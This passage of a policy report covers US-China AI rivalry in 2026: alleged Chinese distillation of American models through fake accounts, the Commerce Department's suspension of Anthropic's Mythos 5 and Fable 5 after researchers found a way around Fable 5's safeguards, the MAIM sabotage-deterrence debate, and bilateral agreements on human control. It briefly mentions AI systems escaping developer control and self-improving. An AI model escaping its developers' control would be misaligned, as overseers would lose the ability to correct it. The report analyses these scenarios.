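Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, and other companies confirmed its findings in some cases. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and in September the US government supported the accusation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies named Anthropic's three developers plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy.

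Beijing's role is less clear. The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered their actions.

China rejected the charge. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models.

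The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic says that laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, but it complains that rivals used false accounts to copy a product it doesn't sell in China. The ministry didn't address the false accounts. Chinese developers also publish their weights for others to use, which weakens the ministry's point about American firms.

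In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

### How much ability distillation transfers

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek's paper on R1. DeepSeek used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained a Qwen model with about a twentieth as many parameters as R1 on those examples. The smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a hard school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model scored 47 percent.

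MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude were 16 times as numerous as those 800,000 examples, and Moonshot's were four times as numerous, so both could have made a real difference. DeepSeek's amounted to less than a fifth of the 800,000. The comparison is rough, since a model learns more from a long programming session than from a short answer, and the September advisory alleges that DeepSeek also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

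Success in one kind of mathematics doesn't show that distillation transfers all of a model's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers could sell something similar to an American model at a lower price but could not reproduce its full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us".

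Bessent's conclusion holds only for a company that does nothing but imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers from DeepSeek's own model. A model trained with a good grader can keep improving until it answers better than the grader could. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which drew on 18 American models according to the September advisory, ranked above the best public American models at one kind of web design.

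The advisory lists Anthropic's Fable 5 among those 18. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for at most a few weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

Z.ai missed a November release, which The Business Times attributes partly to better American safeguards against distillation. The delay suggests that distillation had been saving at least one developer months of work. Anthropic adds that training on millions of answers takes advanced chips, so distillation doesn't prove that chip controls are useless. But chip controls alone can't protect a lead if rivals can pay to use the models built with those chips and train their own on the answers.

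### Why hacking ability made models a security matter

Defenders and attackers can use the same model to find software flaws, and their requests may look the same. Whether this ability makes people safer depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly system owners install patches.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block requests likely to help an attacker. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also block some harmless requests.

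A head start helps defenders only if they can use a model while attackers cannot. If defenders with early access repaired a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month, 33 percent would be left after five months and 11 percent after ten. This rate is hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out the new flaws that new software brings. The reported lag between Mythos Preview and a Chinese open-weight model with similar hacking ability is five months.

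### The letter of June 12, 2026

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

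The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic already refused to sell to China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the people who lost access were overwhelmingly Americans and customers in friendly countries. A few Chinese users with false accounts also lost access.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, said that this workaround made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that recalling a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry.

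In later tests by Anthropic, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If these results are right, the order withheld from foreigners an ability that a Chinese company was already offering. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk.

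A grudge against Anthropic does not fully explain the restrictions on its models, though some observers suspected a political motive because the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Officials also asked OpenAI to give its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

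Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- The export regulations let BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get an item.

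Neither fits easily. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. A bigger difficulty is that customers send the model questions and get answers while its weights stay on a server, so they never receive the model itself. BIS had long held that such use was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to it, which suggests that the House believed BIS did not yet have that power.

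The government could argue that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as possession, since a rival can use enough of its answers to build an imitation. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though experts can laboriously work back from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled release.

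Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible if the controlled item is a dangerous answer. An answer containing information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool might count as technology under the regulations. That would support blocking such answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute.

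A court might have settled the question. On June 23, Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under licence, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the less dangerous public version, remained unavailable for another four days.

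Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The withdrawal probably left the court little to decide, and the government's claim that access is an export remained unresolved.

Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts routine programming more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn it faster about misuse. Officials did not explain which of these changed their minds.

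These promises may last longer than the controls. A June 2 executive order had only asked developers to show the government new models voluntarily before release. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. He also said, according to the same article, that such letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications get. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies.

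### Whether a lead of months is worth protecting

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial is futile. Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones despite years of chip controls, and a government that suddenly cuts off a service gives foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. No company trains a model overnight, so the letter can only have affected when these models were released and how they were advertised. Customers still had good reason to take the advertising seriously, since losing a service for 18 days can be very costly to a business that depends on it.

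Some attempts to slow copying are still useful. Guarding weights against theft takes nothing away from foreign customers and keeps rivals from getting a complete model at once. Blocking distillation inconveniences some honest users, but it seems to have delayed Z.ai. Both measures preserve a lead without closing the service to everyone else. The June order gave up much of the lead's value because defenders lost access to the models too.

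The importance of a lead of a few months depends on what it is used for. In ordinary business, it may matter less than the trust Washington lost in June. In software security, owners who act quickly could fix most of the dangerous flaws in five months. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement soon would give up far more for the same five months.

The United States can't decide alone how long that lead lasts. Lutnick could order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but he has no such power over Moonshot or Z.ai, and once either publishes weights, nobody can withdraw them. Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. That would give American defenders more time, but Chinese companies would lose the foreign users they won by publishing weights.

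## The proposal to deter an AI breakthrough by threat of sabotage

A government that expects its rival to reach an AI breakthrough first could threaten to sabotage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the United States and China were already heading for a standoff built on such threats. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time.

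### The argument for MAIM

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could threaten the survival of its rivals.
2. Rivals could see such a project coming.
3. They could disrupt it before it succeeded.
4. Every government knows this, so each holds back.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a lead in AI could be very dangerous because a country with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. It might also find a way around nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive self-improvement is the most plausible route to such a lead.

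A rival would also be in danger if the developer lost control of its system. Even a government that fully trusted American intentions would therefore have reason to fear an American project, and so would American allies.

Under MAIM, a government that saw such a project would escalate in steps, to give its rival chances to back down. It would start with spying and covert interference, move to open attacks on the project if those failed, and in the extreme case widen the conflict beyond AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments discuss what would provoke them, allow some form of inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

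*Superintelligence Strategy* pairs MAIM with two other policies. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and competitiveness would strengthen the United States' own AI industry. Nonproliferation is in tension with MAIM because it requires laboratories to guard their model weights closely, whereas a threat of sabotage works best if the rival can get into them. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to adopt the strongest cybersecurity. But poor security would help criminals as well as Chinese intelligence.

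If the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is right, the security of the United States and China in AI depends heavily on what the other does. Even a country far ahead could not make itself safe by reaching a breakthrough first, because its rival would sabotage the attempt.

### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
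| What a government must detect | Missiles on their way | Research progress, often inside ordinary data centres |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear strike | A kind of AI research that is hard to define exactly |
| What keeps the balance stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to attack |

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt it has the other three: a force that survives a first strike, a response that is almost sure to succeed, and weapons that cannot escape their owner's control.

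Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They argue that a state practising MAIM stops the dangerous project directly, so it doesn't need to survive an attack first, and that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, however, both the United States and China have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

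Their answer about attribution is also incomplete. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but the rival won't know who is objecting or what would make the attacks stop. It could even lead to war with the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja point out, as does Delaney, that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, may have more reason than China to attack an American project, and Washington might blame Beijing.

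Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, raises a deeper objection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate even after being attacked, which made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. A nuclear power that receives a doubtful warning can wait because it will still be able to retaliate, but a government that waits under MAIM may lose its only chance to act.

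### What a rival could see

Much of the debate appeared in AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. Jason Ross Arnold argues there, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data could matter just as much without being visible in satellite images. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

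Arnold warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that brought China close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that even experts' assessments of it are often wrong.

The two countries would probably not be equally able to monitor each other's AI work. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as very lax, which helps Chinese spies, while China's government is freer to watch for foreign ones. American analysts can at least study China's open-weight models.

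Total secrecy has a poor record, however. Hatz summarises a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects key ideas to leak from AI projects even if they match the security of Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the bomb. That supports the claim that rivals would learn something, but doesn't show that they would learn it in time. A spy who can follow a project closely can also steal from it. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts this and says that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

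### Red lines and the time left to act

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people.

In practice, one could gradually turn into the other. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If the share of the work that AI does rises a little each month, China has no obvious reason to act in any particular month. Strategists call this salami slicing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as a serious weakness of the proposal. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it shares the view that governments may need to stop such projects.

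Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines can work without being exact. The United States has suggested that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has brought down its power grid to find the limit. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because an attack on a power grid is a single hostile act that everyone would recognise, while companies automate research every day for ordinary commercial reasons.

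The speed of recursive self-improvement matters just as much. MIRI reports that some people think it could move too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after full automation, which would leave plenty of time.

MAIM can work only if the speed of AI progress falls within a fairly narrow range. If progress is very fast, the rival finds out too late to respond. If it is very slow, the rival can keep up by copying or stealing, so neither side gains a lead worth a war. Delaney thinks a pace in between, measured in months to years, probably gives China time to notice and respond.

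MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to detect than a research method. But a line that early would also forbid much harmless AI, so it amounts to a limit on AI development in general, enforced by threats.

### What sabotage could achieve

Frontier AI depends on a fragile chip supply chain and on very large data centres, which cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could exploit these weaknesses today, and that a developer would lose much of its lead in the time it took to protect against them all.

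MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. The most famous attack of this kind, the computer worm Stuxnet, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI. In two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both countries' AI kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI admits that these games are a limited sample.

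*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a similar picture using a mathematical model. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings both countries the most growth, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. The attacks happen in this model and neither side gives up, whereas in MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make attacks unnecessary. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the model less stable, but adding the shared dangers of AI can create conditions for cooperation.

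Distributed training could make sabotage even harder. Developers would split a training run among several sites, which exchange their results over a network, so losing one site would not end the run. Wildeford and Delaney think this trend, along with hidden or underground data centres, could put AI out of reach of a limited attack. Hendrycks and Khoja seem right about how development works now, because the largest training runs still need huge numbers of closely connected chips. But a government that took MAIM seriously would have a strong reason to disperse those chips.

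Some of China's computing is already spread across other countries. If a Chinese developer trained a dangerous model in Malaysia, sabotage by the United States would mean attacking a data center in a friendly state and disrupting the work of every other customer there. China would face a similar problem if an American developer trained one in Abu Dhabi. The United States could more easily ask the Malaysian government to cut the data center's power, an option that has no equivalent in analogies to nuclear deterrence.

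Mazarr doubts that either country could credibly threaten an open attack, because he thinks neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A successful cyberattack might also bring retaliation, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. It could push a developer towards safer methods or force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the developer ignored every warning and fortified its project, rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. This last claim is doubtful, because a laboratory would buy much the same protection against thieves, so rivals could misread its intentions, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

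### When a threat deters and when it provokes a strike

An illustrative calculation shows how detection and sabotage work together. Let d be the chance that the laggard detects the leader's project in time, and s the chance that it then stops the project. The project fails with probability ds. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader, failure costs it 25, and holding back is worth nothing either way. The leader holds back if

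25ds > 100(1 − ds), which means ds > 0.8.

With d at 95 percent and s at 90 percent, ds is 0.855 and the threat works. If d falls to 50 percent, ds is 0.45 and the leader goes ahead. The leader would then be deterred only if its loss from failure exceeded 122, more than the prize is worth. Sabotaging the project alone could hardly cause a loss that large. The laggard would have to threaten targets outside AI, and MIRI warns that this makes uncontrolled escalation more likely.

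Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the related objection that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. In the example, the leader then loses nothing more by trying and failing than by giving up, so it holds back only if it is certain to fail.

The laggard has its own decision to make. Suppose it receives an ambiguous warning and thinks there is a probability p that the leader is making a real attempt. A breakthrough would cost the laggard 100, and launching an attack would cost it 20 because of the likely retaliation. It can attack now, or wait and attack only if it finds clear proof. Attacking now costs it less on average if

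p > 20 / [100s(1 − d) + 20d].

| Chance of detecting the project (d) | Chance of stopping it (s) | Does the threat deter the leader? | The laggard attacks now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | Yes | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | No | 36% |
| 95% | 30% | No | 98% |
| 50% | 30% | No | 80% |

MAIM works as intended only when sabotage is likely to succeed and warning is likely to be reliable. The most dangerous combination is effective sabotage with poor warning, because the country that is behind then does best to attack even if it thinks the alarm is probably false. Mazarr and his colleagues feared this outcome and called it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

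Sabotage that rarely works gives the laggard little reason to attack on suspicion, but it also removes much of the leader's reason to hold back. Getting to that point is risky because the laggard may attack before its chances fall. Suppose the laggard has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project today, expects only a 30 percent chance once the leader has fortified it, and has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. On these numbers, the laggard should attack if p is above 24 percent. Arnold describes how such fears could reinforce each other, with each government considering striking first because it expects the other to.

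False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the leader has a 20 percent chance of suffering an attack even when it holds back, ds must exceed 0.84 to deter it, up from 0.8.

The more the laggard would lose in a war, the less inclined it is to attack, but its threat also becomes less believable. If an attack meant a loss of 60 instead of 20, then with d at 50 percent and s at 90 percent, the laggard should wait until p is above 80 percent. With s at 30 percent, it shouldn't attack even with certain proof, since it would lose 60 to avoid an expected loss of 30.

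Better detection helps in every version of the example, which is the best argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't make a precise threat about research it can't yet see. Verified limits on development would avoid this problem if the two governments could agree on them without threats.

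Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack American AI effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument comes true. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and they leave out the best case for MAIM, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack.

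### Protection instead of threats

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States rejects MAIM, fortifies its data centres, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack on the centres. This would preserve the chance of an outright American victory, but it would also create the dangerous period in which China might feel it had to act before the defences were ready.

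Mazarr also wants stronger defences, combined with reassurance. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence on Chinese programmes, enough American investment to avoid falling far behind, and a broad effort to protect society against AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and accidents. He accepts that the promises alone would not achieve much because the two governments trust each other so little.

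His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar argument in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

These proposals depend on Mazarr's prediction that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no one moment gives a country total dominance. If he is right, the country that is behind has little to gain from a desperate attack, and defences against hackers and terrorists are useful anyway. If recursive self-improvement instead produces a sudden jump, stronger American defences would not reassure China, which would fear what the United States might do with the result. Such defences also do little about an American system that escapes its developers' control, unless they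 lead the developers to build it more carefully.

### The response in Washington and Beijing

American policy already resembles the two policies that accompany MAIM, but the main chip controls predate *Superintelligence Strategy* by more than two years, so they are not evidence of its influence.

There is less evidence of MAIM itself. MIRI noted in April 2025 that, apart from export controls, governments were not visibly threatening or sabotaging each other to stop AI progress. Mazarr later wrote that neither side seemed to be thinking in such terms, since American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there.

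Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely study a rival's technology, so both countries may well have secret plans for attacking data centres. But a plan can't deter a country that doesn't know about it. MAIM would require at least one government to say, publicly or in private talks, what it would not tolerate. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could help prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to any red line.

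The debate over MAIM has been largely American, and Chinese scholars' views on the proposal are much less clear than their views on the AI competition itself. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current language models can lead to superintelligence.

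Such doubts make a Chinese attack less likely for now, since few governments would risk war to stop a technology they don't expect to work. But they also make Beijing easier to surprise. If American developers did start full recursive self-improvement, Chinese leaders might change their minds within weeks, with no agreed red lines and little time to verify what was happening.

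## Agreements on human control, dialogue and incident warnings, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of this is in a treaty. After each meeting the two governments published separate accounts, known as readouts or fact sheets, and the evidence for a promise is much stronger if the promise appears in both.

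### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Foreign Ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

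That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments described this in their readouts in nearly the same words. The commitment was new for China, but Britain, France and the United States had made it in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same.

The promise was easy for both leaders to make, since neither is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him. It also covers only the final decision, not the assessment of warnings that comes before it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. A leader who had ten minutes to act and was given a confident but mistaken AI assessment would still be in control in the sense of the Lima statement. Neither government can inspect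 the other's command systems to see how much they rely on AI.

### From the Beijing summit to the New York talks

President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gives fairness and reciprocity as the basis for this relationship. The official Chinese wording in September put "respect" before both terms. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine.

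An article from Fudan University credits the summit with giving talks on AI a more pragmatic framework. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* are less sure that the new channels for dialogue will achieve much.

Reuters reported on July 21 that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on July 17. Those partnerships are very unlikely to have been the main reason, because the two governments had already been considering official talks for months.

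The first exchange took place in New York on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part (Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that this round of trade talks had included a first dialogue on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

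Responsibility for AI talks had therefore moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The tariff negotiators have the authority to make deals and direct access to their leaders, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But they also negotiate over chips and rare earths, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt talks about AI safety.

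### What the two governments announced in September

Xi met Trump in the Oval Office on September 24. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, in which Xi says that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and must keep it under human control. According to the readout, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and called for more cooperation.

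Trump had sounded quite different in his own post hours earlier, saying that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He had told the United Nations that week that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so the Chinese account is the only source for the sentence about humanity. If Trump did say it, he was describing AI as a threat to everyone, the kind of threat that Buzan and Wæver's macrosecuritisation requires.

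The formal results came out on September 25 and 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both the White House fact sheet and the text from China's State Council.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
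| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. American officials use the new term as Trump's name for AI, but researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that don't yet exist. An official who took the term literally could argue that the American version doesn't cover a serious accident with an ordinary model.

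The two texts otherwise match closely, and neither requires anything beyond talking and setting up the channel. Both leaders could present the result as their own. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh, between joint drug investigations and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. It also reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could also matter for AI, because the two countries would probably communicate about a military drone accident through their armed forces, though the Chinese list does not link the two.

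Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This limit on the new dialogue leaves room for exchanging views and warnings, but it is less clear whether it allows a shared safety test that both countries' developers would have to pass.

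### Shenzhen, November 19, 2026

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not mentioned these subjects in its public summary of the dialogue.

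Nine days later, soon after Washington tightened its chip rules, Trump and Xi met on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. They talked for about an hour, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trade, Taiwan and drugs also came up, so they can't have spent long on AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

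- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would forbid weapons that both countries may well want to keep. Some American warships, for example, have carried guns since the 1980s that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The third version would change almost nothing, since commanders and political leaders already decide when to launch a major operation. Under it, a human could start an operation and leave all the later targeting to software.

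The Chinese readout does not confirm any of the three. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's account, in which Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi doesn't mention military decisions, and the account presents the remark as his view, not as something the two leaders agreed on. It does record one agreement, to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. It also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

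The two accounts are compatible, since an AI that always stays under human control presumably would not start a war by itself. Xi may also have said more in private than Beijing published. But both governments' readouts included the Lima statement about nuclear weapons, whereas the wider promise depends on a Treasury secretary's television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

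### Whether the dialogue met, and what it has not defined

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November exchange. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' hour together as the exchange. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session. There is no public list of participants. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce that a session had taken place or set a new date.

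Neither government has said what counts as an incident, who will staff the incident channel, or what each side should do after an alert.

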